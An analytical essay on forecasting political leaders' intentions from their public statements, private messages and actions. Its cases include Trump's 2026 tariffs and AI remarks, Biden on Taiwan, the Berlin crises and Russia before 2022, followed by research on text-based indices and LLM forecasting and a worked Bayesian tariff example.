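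| Section 338 (1930) | Discrimination against American commerce | 50% |

Trump began with tariffs under Section 122, which required no long investigation. He promised a rate of 15% but left it at 10%. In May a trade court ruled against these tariffs, but the government kept collecting them during its appeal. Meanwhile, the trade representative's office opened Section 301 investigations into excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies and the enforcement of forced-labour rules in 60. Officials said they wanted "virtually unchanged tariff revenue". In July, as the 150-day limit on the Section 122 tariffs approached, Trump announced a third round of tariffs. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he had based them on alleged labour violations to get around the court's limits.

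A forecaster who knew only Trump's long-standing aim could have predicted in February that broad tariffs would return within months, but not which countries would face a 10% rate and which 12.5%. The average effective tariff was 22.5% just after the April 2025 announcement. A year later it was about 12%, still roughly five times its level before his second term.

The laws also explain some of the details. The replacement tariff was due to end in July because Section 122 allows only 150 days, and officials talked about forced labour because Section 301 requires an unfair practice. The reasons a government gives for a policy may therefore reflect what the law requires more than what the government wants. The 50% rate in Trump's August post on Canadian cars may also have come from the law, since it is the maximum under Section 338.

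A stable aim is easy to find in hindsight, because anyone who has talked in public for forty years has said something that fits what they later did. Trump called himself "very pro-choice" in 1999 and later appointed three of the judges who ended the constitutional right to abortion. What a leader does after a defeat is better evidence of their aims than old interviews. When the court ruled against Trump's tariffs, he could have abandoned them and blamed the judges, but he spent the next five months replacing the tariffs.

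### Taking him "seriously, not literally"

In September 2016 the journalist Salena Zito wrote in *The Atlantic* that the press took Trump literally but not seriously, while his supporters took him seriously but not literally. People soon began using her phrase as advice on how to interpret him.

The advice can produce a testable forecast if someone says in advance what "seriously" means. In January 2025, for example, a forecaster could have predicted that the average tariff would at least double within a year, but that Trump would not impose most of his threatened tariffs in full and on time. Either prediction could have been wrong, but the first was right, and Bloomberg's count suggests that the second was too.

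Without such a definition, the advice fits any outcome. If Trump had acquired Greenland, people who follow the advice could have said he was serious, and since he hasn't, they can say he didn't mean it literally. Someone who thinks he was serious about Greenland should name a lesser result that would count, such as a new American base there by the end of 2027, and admit being wrong if it doesn't happen. The deadline is essential because without one, they could always say the result is still to come.

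The advice also gives no way to tell which statements to take literally. By the time the White House published its July notice of tariffs on Canada, officials had already done much of the work of turning the tariffs into policy. A reasonable rule is to read documents like that literally and to treat a post with no such work behind it only as evidence of the direction of policy.

### Between a statement and a policy

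Leaders can do some things alone. On 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, Trump pardoned or commuted the sentences of about 1,500 people charged over the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Cancelling a policy usually takes much less work than designing one. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. He took more than 16 months to issue a full order of his own, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

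Most policies need legal authority, money, and an agency willing to carry them out. Some also need votes in Congress or the help of allies, and courts can stop nearly any policy.

Trump's 2017 statements on transgender soldiers show how slowly a statement can become policy, even when it comes from the commander-in-chief. On 26 July he tweeted that the government would not "accept or allow" transgender people to serve "in any capacity". The next day General Joseph Dunford, the most senior military officer, told the armed forces that nothing would change until the defence secretary had received the president's direction. Trump signed a memorandum in August, but federal courts blocked it, and transgender recruits began to enlist in January 2018. The Pentagon then wrote a narrower policy that let some serving troops stay. The Supreme Court allowed this version in January 2019, and it took effect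 that April, more than 20 months after the tweets.

It was a mistake to dismiss Trump's tweets, but also to forecast a ban within a year. He kept his aim, while the Pentagon and the courts changed the timing and the terms. Biden ended the restrictions in 2021. Trump returned in 2025 and signed an order in his first week. His defence secretary supported it, and in May the Supreme Court let him enforce it. Trump's opinion had changed little since the first attempt, but the second took just over three months.

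A signed order can still fail if the legislature refuses to fund it. Two days after taking office in 2009, Obama ordered the closure of the Guantánamo Bay prison within a year. Congress then barred him from spending money to move the prisoners to the United States, and the prison is still open.

Allies can block the parts of a policy that depend on them. Trump wanted European help in the war with Iran, but Spain and Italy refused the use of their bases or airspace. He went to war anyway, so their refusal mainly affected how he could fight.

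Forecasters should also consider what happens if Congress does nothing. A proposed minimum wage increase would fail, whereas many presidential decisions stand unless Congress has the votes to overturn them. A divided Congress can therefore be a strong obstacle to one announced policy and hardly any obstacle to another.

### Biden on Taiwan

The United States has long avoided saying whether it would fight if China attacked Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. A 1979 law commits it to supplying Taiwan with defensive weapons, but not to defending the island.

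Joe Biden seemed to go beyond official US policy on Taiwan four times in 13 months. In August 2021 he listed Taiwan alongside allies that the United States has promised to defend. That October, asked whether he would defend Taiwan, he said, "Yes, we have a commitment to do that." He said yes again in Tokyo in May 2022 and on television that September, when the interviewer asked specifically about American troops. Officials said each time that policy had not changed, and Biden said so himself after the Tokyo remark.

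Biden's four "yes" answers on defending Taiwan are harder to explain as slips than one would be. A careless speaker should sometimes err in the other direction, but Biden never said he would leave Taiwan to fight alone. He also knew the subject well. As a senator, he had voted for the 1979 law, and in 2001 he criticised President George W. Bush for a similar promise, arguing that an option to defend Taiwan was different from an obligation to do so.

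The legal position and official wording did not change, and from 2021 Biden consistently appeared willing to fight for Taiwan. At first he inaccurately described this as an existing American commitment, but later he just said what he would do. His government kept selling weapons to Taiwan and in 2023 began sending some from American stocks, but it signed no defence treaty. China did not invade, so Biden's willingness to fight was not tested.

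Biden's staff were the better source for predicting what the State Department would say the following month, but Biden's own answers deserved more weight in predicting what the United States would do if China invaded Taiwan, because he would have given the order. His answers were not conclusive, since he would have decided only after hearing from his generals, Congress and Japan, whose bases American forces would need. His staff may also have agreed with him but softened his words to avoid provoking China.

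Biden's remarks were evidence about him personally, so they lost most of their value when he left office in January 2025. The official wording was less dramatic but lasted longer. Trump has generally refused to say what he would do.

### The condition on the Saudi nuclear deal

On 22 July 2026 the American and Saudi energy ministers signed an agreement on civilian nuclear power. Neither government mentioned Israel. The next day Trump posted that the deal "will be approved, but is totally subject to Saudi Arabia joining" the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have established relations with Israel. Asked why nobody had mentioned this condition before, his press secretary called him the "final dealmaker", according to ABC11's *Trump adds new condition to Saudi nuclear deal* (2026).

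Trump had already wanted Saudi Arabia to join the accords, but making the nuclear deal depend on it was new. The timing suggests he was reacting to conservative commentators, who had just asked why he was giving the Saudis so much for nothing. But the condition could also have been a bargaining demand, or a preference that his negotiators had failed to get into the text.

A month after the post, an official told ABC News that the deal "will only move forward if Saudi Arabia joins" (*Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress*, 2026), which suggests the post was more than a flash of temper. Yet the administration had sent the agreement to Congress the day before, on 24 August. Lee, Kim and Madhani could not establish at the time whether the classified document contained the condition (*Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress*, 2026). It did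 not, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, 2026).

Sending the agreement to Congress mattered more than repeating the condition, because it started a 90-day review, after which the agreement can take effect without a vote. Zengerle (2026), in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, reported on 1 December that the Senate would vote within days on a resolution to block the agreement, and that the resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers. Trump could also veto it. Saudi officials seem to have understood that the submission mattered more. Andrew Leber, a Middle East scholar, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they found the post surprising and annoying, but AGSI reports that they have avoided arguing with Trump and concentrated on the formal steps.

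AGSI expects the agreement to take effect in December. Saudi Arabia is very unlikely to have joined the accords by then, since it wants a clear path to a Palestinian state first and Israel's prime minister rejects one. Trump could still enforce his condition by withholding the U.S. diplomatic note, since agreements of this kind normally take effect only when the two governments exchange notes. He could also let the agreement take effect and say the condition applies to actual reactor sales. "Move forward" is vague enough to allow that, so a forecaster should specify which step the forecast is about.

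Trump also wrote that there would be "no enrichment" of uranium, a process that can produce reactor fuel or, if taken further, material for bombs. But the agreement leaves open the possibility of enrichment in Saudi Arabia after a two-year joint study. If the study starts when the agreement takes effect, it will end around December 2028, weeks before Trump leaves office. His statement may well hold true while he is president and still be a poor guide to what the agreement allows.

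### Trump on AI in autumn 2026

On 14 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for more government oversight, Trump posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

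Trump's tone changed, from denying the danger to calling it manageable. He may have learned something, since he had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before announcing the task force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He may also have been addressing different audiences, with midterm elections on 3 November. He probably had not changed his mind about regulation, since he rejected it again two weeks later.

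Trump consistently opposed general rules and argued that they would help China. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, describes him as an "AI accelerationist from the start". But he accepts some government control. In the September posts he boasted that his administration had stopped the AI company Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and the government had earlier banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models for a time. He seems to object to rules that would bind him as well as the companies, but to be comfortable deciding case by case. If so, most of his remarks that autumn are consistent with each other.

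The government did much less than the change of tone might suggest. Trump took two steps, neither of which required companies to do anything. He ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). He also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the task force, which is to consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the next day that he had not said what powers the task force would have.

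"I don't mind guardrails" is therefore weak evidence that binding rules are coming. A forecaster who accepts this account of Trump's aims should expect him to remain willing to act against a particular company that alarms or annoys him, but to refuse to sign a bill in 2027 that makes companies get outside approval before releasing powerful models. The new Democratic Congress may send him such a bill, and if he signs it, the account is wrong.

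## Inferring intent from actions, private messages and wording

When a leader's public statements could mean several things, a forecaster can also look at the government's actions, its officials' private messages and their choice of words. This evidence isn't automatically more reliable than a speech, since a government can stage a troop movement or lie to an ambassador. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote about this problem in his first book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to H-Diplo | ISSF's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022), he described the book's driving idea as "why should we believe anything?"

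### Signals and indices

Jervis separated signals from indices. A signal is a statement or gesture that a government can make whether or not it is sincere. An index is evidence of intent that the observer thinks the government cannot easily fake. Jack Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), describes indices as too costly, or too much a part of the actor, to fake. He treats the distinction as an early version of the one between cheap talk and costly signals. The match isn't exact, because a government sends a costly signal to be believed but may hope that nobody notices an index.

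The US customs bulletin of August 2026 was close to an index. Officials wrote it so that importers would pay the right tariff the next morning, and they had no obvious reason to use it to influence Ottawa.

A government that learns others are watching an index can start to manage what they see. In 1995 American satellites detected preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Indian desert, and the American ambassador showed Indian officials the evidence to persuade them to stop. India did not test, but the Indians had learned what the Americans could see. In 1998 they worked mostly at night and hid their equipment by day, and their tests of five nuclear devices surprised American intelligence.

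In an invented example, a government moves blood supplies to the front before 90% of its invasions and in 10% of its bluffs. The likelihood ratio is 9, so an analyst who sees the blood should raise the estimated chance of invasion from 20% to 69%. The government then learns that foreign analysts look for blood and starts moving it in 60% of its bluffs. The ratio falls to 1.5, and seeing the blood now raises the estimate from 20% to only 27%. If the government also learns to hide the blood before real invasions, an analyst who sees none can no longer treat its absence as good evidence against an invasion.

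An index loses its value faster if it is easy to fake. A government can deploy a few refrigerated lorries for little money, but keeping an army in the field all winter is expensive.

A government can leak a secret document to send a signal. *Assessing the Applicability of Natural Language Processing to Traditional Social Science Methodology* (LeMay, Lane and colleagues, 2025) cites research on a nuclear targeting directive from the Carter administration. Officials leaked it to the *New York Times* so that the Soviet Union would know that American missiles were aimed at its political leaders. A forecaster who reads a leaked memo should therefore ask who wanted it made public.

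### Khrushchev's two ultimatums

West Berlin lay more than 100 miles inside East Germany, and American, British and French troops had been there since the end of the Second World War. In November 1958, Khrushchev threatened to give East Germany control of the routes into the city, an ultimatum he later dropped. One historian has called the speech in which he made the threat "ninety percent improvisation", but the Soviet government repeated its terms in a formal note 17 days later.

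Khrushchev issued his second Berlin ultimatum at a summit with Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. He threatened to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany and end the Western powers' access to West Berlin if they did not accept his terms. In July Kennedy went on television to warn Americans about the danger of nuclear war and discuss fallout shelters. Khrushchev withdrew his deadline in October.

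Meanwhile East Germany had built the Berlin Wall. On 15 June its leader, Walter Ulbricht, told reporters that nobody intended to build one, but on the night of 12 August his government closed the border. A forecaster who relied on public statements that summer would have expected a treaty but not a wall.

### What moved opinion in the White House

In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) used the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963 to test which kinds of Soviet and East German behaviour changed American minds. They digitised more than 18,000 documents and compared them with a list of hostile actions.

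| What they measured | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements | US government translations of broadcasts and press releases | 10,715 documents |
| Private statements | State Department cables and records of conversations | 3,977 documents |
| Hostile actions | *New York Times* reports | 91 events |
| American assessments | White House files on Berlin | 3,726 documents |

They split the documents into 300-word passages and classified about 1,900 of them by hand. For Soviet statements, they recorded whether the speaker expressed willingness to use force over Berlin, openly or by implication. For White House documents, they recorded whether the writer perceived such willingness. They then trained a statistical model on the hand-classified passages and used it to score the rest.

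To find hostile actions, they searched the newspaper's Berlin coverage for words such as "seize" and "raid", and read the 1,601 articles that came up. In 81 of the 91 events they kept, military convoys or transports were stopped or detained. The others included the building of the Berlin Wall and seven nuclear or missile tests.

Actions had the largest effect. Over the long run, each action raised the number of White House documents expressing concern by 12% to 16% of the weekly average of about 2.5. A private threat from a senior official raised it by 5% to 8%, and a public one by 2% to 3%, which was too little to distinguish from no effect.

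Katagiri and Min think public statements did worse because they were noisier. Soviet leaders were speaking to their own citizens, their allies and the West at once, and the model's scores for their public statements varied more than those for their private ones. They also varied more from June to November 1961, when the crisis was at its worst and a public threat should have been clearest. That period has too few weeks to show whether public threats affected the White House more then.

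The ranking is less certain than it sounds. Among senior officials, the margin of error for public threats is wide enough that they could have had as large an effect as private ones. The method also assumes that when threats and White House concern rose in the same week, one caused the other. And a count of documents partly measures workload, because officials write memos about how to handle a stopped convoy regardless of what they have concluded about Khrushchev.

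By contrast, *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2023) describes a survey experiment in which Americans judged how likely a country was to stand firm in an imaginary crisis. Both public and private threats raised their estimates, public threats slightly more. The two results are compatible, because a public threat may be more convincing when people notice it but less likely to be noticed. The survey respondents read a short description with the threat clearly marked, whereas White House officials had to pick threats out of thousands of pages.

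### Belief is not accuracy

Katagiri and Min measured what the White House believed, not whether those beliefs were correct. For example, they count the Berlin Wall as a hostile action, and it did alarm Washington. But it also stopped East Germans from leaving, which had been Khrushchev's most urgent problem. In September 1962 he told Hans Kroll, the West German ambassador in Moscow, that the wall had allowed him to put off the peace treaty. The wall may therefore have made war less likely, even though it looked like a step towards war.

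In the same conversation, Khrushchev said he would go ahead with the treaty soon after the American elections that November, and Kroll was convinced. The message was private and came in person from the man who would make the decision. The model estimated a 71% chance that the cable reporting it expressed willingness to use force. Khrushchev never signed a treaty that ended Western access, so his private statement predicted his actions no better than his public ultimatums did.

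Actions can be as hard to interpret as words. In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Nixon's administration put American forces worldwide on higher alert to signal resolve to the Soviet Union. The alert puzzled Soviet leaders, many of whom decided that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

Most forecasters also have no access to the private messages. The cables that Katagiri and Min read stayed secret for decades, and the private remarks that reach the press during a crisis are usually ones that somebody wanted to publicise.

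### Leaders and intelligence agencies look at different things

Two parts of the same government can rely on different evidence about the same adversary. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), an article related to the book *Knowing the Adversary*, examines this in British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American assessments of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan administrations. The research draws on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports.

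The three cases Yarhi-Milo studied best fitted the theory that people notice what is vivid to them or what they are trained to measure. Leaders gave more weight to personal impressions, especially from meeting their counterparts. Intelligence agencies concentrated on military capabilities, because they had spent years learning to count them. Two other theories fitted less well. Signalling theory holds that everyone should pay attention to costly actions, such as signing an arms treaty or invading a neighbour, and the other theory holds that they should watch the size of the adversary's armed forces.

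Neville Chamberlain is a well-known example of a leader misled by a meeting. After he first met Hitler in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who would keep his word. Meeting Hitler in person made the impression strong but not accurate. Figures on weapons production are less vivid, so a busy leader can easily ignore them even when they are reliable.

People also interpret costly actions according to what they already believe. In June 1979 the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, and in December it invaded Afghanistan. An official who trusted the Soviets could treat the treaty as better evidence of their aims, while one who distrusted them could dismiss it as a trick or a way to save money. Observers' theories even determine what they count as an index. They will see riots as a sign of coming aggression only if they think leaders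 start wars to distract people from trouble at home.

This seems to conflict with Katagiri and Min's finding that actions had the most effect. But the actions in their data, such as Soviet soldiers holding up an American convoy, were vivid as well as costly. They also studied week-to-week alarm during a crisis, whereas Yarhi-Milo studied beliefs about an adversary's long-term aims.

Yarhi-Milo does not try to establish whether the leaders or the agencies were right more often, so the research gives no reason to prefer one to the other. It does suggest that a forecaster should check what a foreign leader's forces are doing when a president vouches for that leader after a summit, and consider what else missiles could be for when an agency infers hostile aims from their number.

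### Russia before February 2022

In the spring of 2021 Russia massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine, then announced that they were returning to base. It began another build-up that autumn. By mid-February 2022 American estimates ranged from 150,000 to 190,000 troops.

Russian officials denied throughout the military buildup that they planned to invade Ukraine. In January 2022 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said there would be no war if it depended on Russia. On 15 February, nine days before the invasion, the defence ministry said that some units were going home.

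These denials deserved almost no weight. Their likelihood ratio was close to 1, because a government would have issued them whether it was planning a surprise attack or only holding exercises. Private assurances were no better as evidence. After meeting Vladimir Putin on 7 February, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said Putin had assured him there would be no escalation.

The troops were better evidence, but a government that only wanted to frighten Ukraine into concessions might also have massed them, and the spring build-up had ended without an invasion. Preparations that a bluff did not need were more informative. In late January, American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to the border. Russia knew it was under satellite surveillance, so it could have staged this too, but each extra preparation added to the resources a bluff would require.

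Some of Putin's public statements also pointed towards war. In July 2021 he published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. In December his government demanded that NATO rule out Ukrainian membership and pull its forces back from eastern Europe, which NATO was never likely to accept. A government that wanted to ease tensions had little reason to say any of this, so these statements were better evidence than the denials. Five days before the invasion, the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, told a security conference in Munich that there was no reason for optimism if one took Putin at his word, which he refused to do.

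The American and British governments judged Putin's intentions correctly. American officials later said the two governments had intelligence on Russia's war plans as well as pictures of its troops. Some people without secret intelligence were right too. In *Caught off guard?*, Michaels (2024) reviewed what selected researchers at German think tanks and universities published between 1 November 2021 and 23 February 2022, and judged their warnings timely, accurate and convincing. Michaels argues that such experts are well placed to see weaknesses an attacker might exploit, such as divisions within NATO. But Michaels chose the experts after the invasion, and cites other research suggesting that many analysts and academics did not expect it.

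German officials were much more surprised. Some told Michaels they had expected the high costs to deter Russia from an open invasion. One said officials had been wary of the American and British assessments because they did not know the sources. The German foreign intelligence service told a parliamentary committee on 16 February that Russia was ready to attack but had not yet given the order. Its chief, Bruno Kahl, says the service had been confident for about two weeks that the invasion was coming. But he was in Kyiv when it began, and reportedly had to leave on a 40-hour drive.

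The officials who expected an invasion to be costly were right, as Russia failed to take Kyiv and suffered enormous losses. But they wrongly assumed that Putin expected this too, when he seems to have planned for a quick victory. American officials correctly predicted the invasion, but they also thought that Kyiv might fall within days. This mistake may have helped their forecast, because anyone who realised how well Ukraine would fight had more reason to doubt that Russia would attack.

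### Reading propaganda for intent

Analysts have also tried to infer a government's plans from the wording of its propaganda. During the Second World War, an American monitoring service, whose successor produced the translations Katagiri and Min used, wrote reports inferring German plans and morale from Nazi broadcasts. After the war, the political scientist Alexander George compared these inferences with captured German records in *Propaganda Analysis* (1959).

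The analysts assumed German propaganda served German policy. When a new theme appeared, they asked what the propagandists wanted their audience to think, and what German leaders must have believed for this to be worth saying. Counting words was often less useful than noticing a single new phrase or a sudden silence. British analysts reasoned this way about propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels's promises of a secret weapon. They assumed he would not raise German hopes unless the weapon existed, or raise them too early, and from this they estimated when it might be ready. The first V-1 flying bombs hit London in June 1944.

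George judged that most of the inferences he could check were correct. His test was unusually fair because the analysts had written down their inferences during the war, so nobody could adjust them to fit what happened. But he could check only the inferences for which records survived, and some of the correct ones may have been easy to guess from the military situation.

The method also depends on tight central control. Goebbels's ministry gave newspapers and radio stations daily instructions, so a change of wording was probably deliberate. A president who writes his own posts may change his wording for no reason.

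### Simpler language before wars

In a 1977 study, the psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock scored how leaders reason in public statements, whatever the subject. Their measure, integrative complexity, runs from 1 to 7. A speaker who sees only one side of an issue scores 1. Recognising several legitimate points of view raises the score, and explaining how they relate raises it further.

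Suedfeld and Tetlock compared crises that ended in war, such as that of 1914, with crises that did not, such as the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders' statements were less complex in the crises that led to war. Complexity fell as the 1914 crisis reached its peak and rose as the Cuban one did. Later studies by Suedfeld and other colleagues found similar drops before several Middle Eastern wars and surprise attacks.

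These studies do not give a hit rate that a forecaster could use, because the researchers chose crises whose outcomes they already knew. A forecaster also needs to know how often complexity falls when no war follows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complexity falls before 80% of wars and in 20% of peaceful months, and that a war starts in 1% of months. The chance of war after a fall in complexity is then only about 4%.

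Leaders who have already decided to fight may speak more simply because they have nothing left to weigh up. A drop in complexity may also have other causes, such as fatigue, a new speechwriter or an approaching election.

### What the *People's Daily* puts on its front page

Julian Chan and Weifeng Zhong's Policy Change Index (2019) applies machine learning to the *People's Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, without requiring anyone to understand the articles. Chan and Zhong trained a model on five years of articles to predict which ones the editors would put on the front page, then tested it on the articles that followed. If the model suddenly did worse, the editors had probably changed their priorities, and they took this as a sign that policy was about to change too.

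The index goes back to 1951, and its peaks coincide with some of the largest changes in modern Chinese history, including the Great Leap Forward of 1958 and the economic reforms that began in 1978. A party would plausibly prepare its members for a new policy by changing what its newspaper emphasises.

The index shows that something is changing, but a person still has to read the articles to find out what. That makes it easy to credit the index with a correct prediction after the fact, because China has announced a major policy in most years since 1951 and almost any peak will be close to one. A stricter test would fix in advance how high a peak must be, which kinds of policy count and how soon the change must follow. Party editors could also start managing the front page if they learned that foreign analysts relied on the index.

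Searching many words makes accidental matches even more likely. Suppose a researcher checks 10,000 words against five past wars, and each word has a 20% chance of becoming more common before any given date. About three words will have become more common before all five wars by luck alone. They would look like perfect warning signs but wouldn't help predict a sixth war.

### Language models and an actor's record

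Computers can now sort far more text than George's analysts could, but sorting text does not by itself produce a forecast. LeMay and colleagues searched presidential directives from Reagan to Clinton for nuclear signalling, using an older technique that groups words that tend to occur together. The program and human analysts both found relevant documents but sometimes labelled them differently.

*Linked Multi-Modal Data on Russian Domestic and Foreign Policy Speeches* (Blinova, Emuru and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of more than 15,000 speeches in English and 19,000 in Russian from the Kremlin and the Russian Foreign Ministry, going back as far as 1999. The official English and Russian versions of a speech sometimes differ, so researchers can compare what the government tells foreigners with what it tells Russians. A more ambitious test would be whether those differences predict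 anything. To be fair, it would have to include the spring of 2021, when Russian troops gathered near Ukraine and then left, as well as February 2022, when they invaded.

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also take an actor's past behaviour into account. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this improves forecasts of how companies, government bodies and others respond to AI policies. For each policy and actor, a model chose from 15 public actions, such as lobbying, suing or complying, or predicted that the actor would do nothing. The score runs from 0 to 1, rising when the model predicts actions that the actor took and falling when it predicts others.

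| What the model knew about the actor's past | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Its full record of actions | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Types of action it took on ten earlier policies | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| The same ten, with a motive for each | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| The same ten, with their targets and the other actors involved | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Always predicting that the actor would comply scored 0.12. An actor's record therefore helped both models, though even the best score was low. Adding motives improved one model's score and slightly lowered the other's. Another AI model had written these motives from the record, so adding them did not directly test public statements.

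The two models differed sharply in how well they predicted that an actor would take no public action, which is often what a forecaster most wants to know about a threat. This was the outcome in just over half of the 2,466 test cases. Given the types of action an actor had taken on ten earlier policies, DeepSeek correctly identified 60% of the no-action cases and Qwen only about 1%.

In a separate test, Le and colleagues asked a model to predict whether AI policies would be adopted. They averaged its accuracy on policies that passed and on policies that failed. The model scored 0.80 when given information about the policy itself, and 0.89 when also given the events that led up to it. A simple rule that used only the policy's jurisdiction scored 0.86, so a base rate could account for most of the model's apparent skill.

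Language models also bring a new form of hindsight. If a model's training data include news reports of what happened, the model may be recalling the outcome when it appears to predict it, even if the question leaves the outcome out. Le and colleagues asked several models about six outcomes from 2023 or later, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly reported all six.

The most reliable remedy is to record forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, as the wartime analysts did. Le and colleagues have set aside 68 dated predictions about policies that were still pending and plan to score them after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

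## Turning a statement into a probability

Suppose that on 1 March a president posts that furniture from a trading partner will face a 30% tariff on 30 May, 90 days later, unless the partner drops its tax on American technology companies. A company that imports the furniture wants to know how likely the tariff is. The threat and the numbers in the company's forecast are invented, but real cases show where each step of the forecast can go wrong.

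### Fixing the event

"Will the tariff happen?" could mean at least four things, and the company gives each a different probability.

| Event | Probability on 1 March |
|---|---|
| By 30 May, the government publishes a notice with the rate and start date | 40% |
| By 30 May, the president signs an order | 28% |
| On 30 May, customs starts collecting the 30% tariff | 25% |
| On 28 August, 90 days later, customs is still collecting it | 18% |

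Signing is a little more likely than collection because presidents sometimes suspend an order before it takes effect. The last figure is lower because a deal or a court ruling could end the tariff over the summer. Two forecasters who say 40% and 18% may therefore agree completely about what the president will do but be forecasting different events.

The company should estimate the probability of the event its decision depends on. If it has a shipment arriving in June, it needs the third probability. If it is thinking of moving production to another country, it should care more about the fourth, or about the probability for a date several years away.

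Announcements are often hard to classify. Ventura (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Unveils New Tariffs for China, the European Union, and More* that the Trump administration proposed tariffs on 14 trading partners on 25 November 2026. The tariff on China would be up to 20% on most of the goods covered, and perhaps 40% if China broke last year's trade truce. The question of whether the United States will "announce a 40% tariff on China" could therefore already have two defensible answers. The proposed 15% tariff on the European Union takes account of some existing duties, so the increase on some goods may be less than 15 percentage points.

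Even the number of targets can be ambiguous. The forced-labour tariffs that took effect on 24 July applied to 60 economies, but *Trump's New Tariffs on Over 80 Countries, Explained* (de Guzman, 2026) uses a higher number, presumably because it counts the EU as 27 countries rather than one economy. Before estimating a probability, a forecaster should write down the rate, the goods, the date and the source that will settle the question.

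### Choosing comparable cases

The company next needs a base rate for the third event, that customs starts collecting the full tariff on time. It could use any of these reference classes:

| Past threats by this president | Carried out in full and on time | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All tariff threats | 12 of 48 | 25% |
| Threats against partners that could retaliate strongly | 1 of 8 | 13% |
| Threats since a court narrowed his powers | 4 of 10 | 40% |

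The trading partner can retaliate and the court has already ruled, so the furniture threat belongs in all three classes. The narrower classes are more relevant but contain so few cases that one more tariff among the eight would raise the rate from 13% to 25%. The company can blend a small class with the broad one. If it counts the broad record as 12 cases with 3 tariffs, the 1 in 8 becomes 4 in 20, or 20%. It starts from 25%, but should repeat the calculation from 13% and 40% to see whether its decision would change.

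The share of threats carried out also depends on the period counted. Treasury & Risk reports that most of the Trump threats that led to full tariffs or to investigations were made between February and September 2025. Counting only the following four months would probably have given a lower rate.

A collection of cases selected by outcome can't provide a rate of follow-through. *Trump's TACO tariff parade* (Grantham-Philips, 2025) reviews tariff threats that came to nothing, so a forecaster who used it as a reference class would conclude that Trump never follows through. Databases that include both outcomes are safer. The Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, publishes one that covers threatened, announced and implemented American tariffs, along with other countries' responses.

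### Updating on a signed order

Suppose the president signs an order before 80% of the tariffs he imposes on time, and the other 20% take effect through an agency's notice. He also signs an order for 10% of the tariff threats he doesn't carry out on time, but then delays, weakens or withdraws it.

Out of 200 threats like this one, 50 lead to the tariff on time, and 40 of those have a signed order. Of the other 150, 15 have one. If the company sees a signed order, the chance of the tariff is therefore 40 in 55, or about 73%. If there is still no signed order on 29 May, the chance of a tariff the next day falls to 10 in 145, or about 7%.

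The starting probability still matters after such strong evidence. A signed order would raise a 13% forecast to 53% and a 40% forecast to 84%. A company that prepares for any tariff with a probability above 50% would prepare in all three cases.

The absence of an order is much weaker evidence in April than on 29 May. If the president signs only a quarter of his orders more than 30 days before the start date, reaching 30 April without one lowers the forecast only from 25% to about 21%. Governments can leave the final step very late. US officials announced the forced-labour tariffs the day before they took effect, although importers had known about the investigation for months. Trump had not signed an order raising tariffs on Canadian cars by early December, but the lack of an order will be much stronger evidence if it continues until 31 December.

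A forecaster should not count the same fact twice. If the company had taken its base rate only from threats with signed orders, that rate would already reflect the order, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio for the order would exaggerate the result.

### Repeated and overlapping evidence

The president then posts the furniture threat four more times. Suppose a single post is 1.5 times as likely if the tariff is coming as if it isn't, and the company's forecast doesn't yet reflect the first post. If the company treated all five posts as independent, it would multiply the odds by 1.5 five times and raise its forecast from 25% to 72%, about as much as a signed order would.

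If the president repeats most of his threats whether or not he means them, the five posts should count as one, and the forecast rises only to 33%. Five officials repeating the same talking points on television should also count roughly once.

Repetition can still be informative if the president tends to repeat the threats he means and forget the others. To find out whether he does, the company would need to compare how often he repeated the past threats he carried out with how often he repeated the ones he dropped, because counting his posts about furniture can't answer that question.

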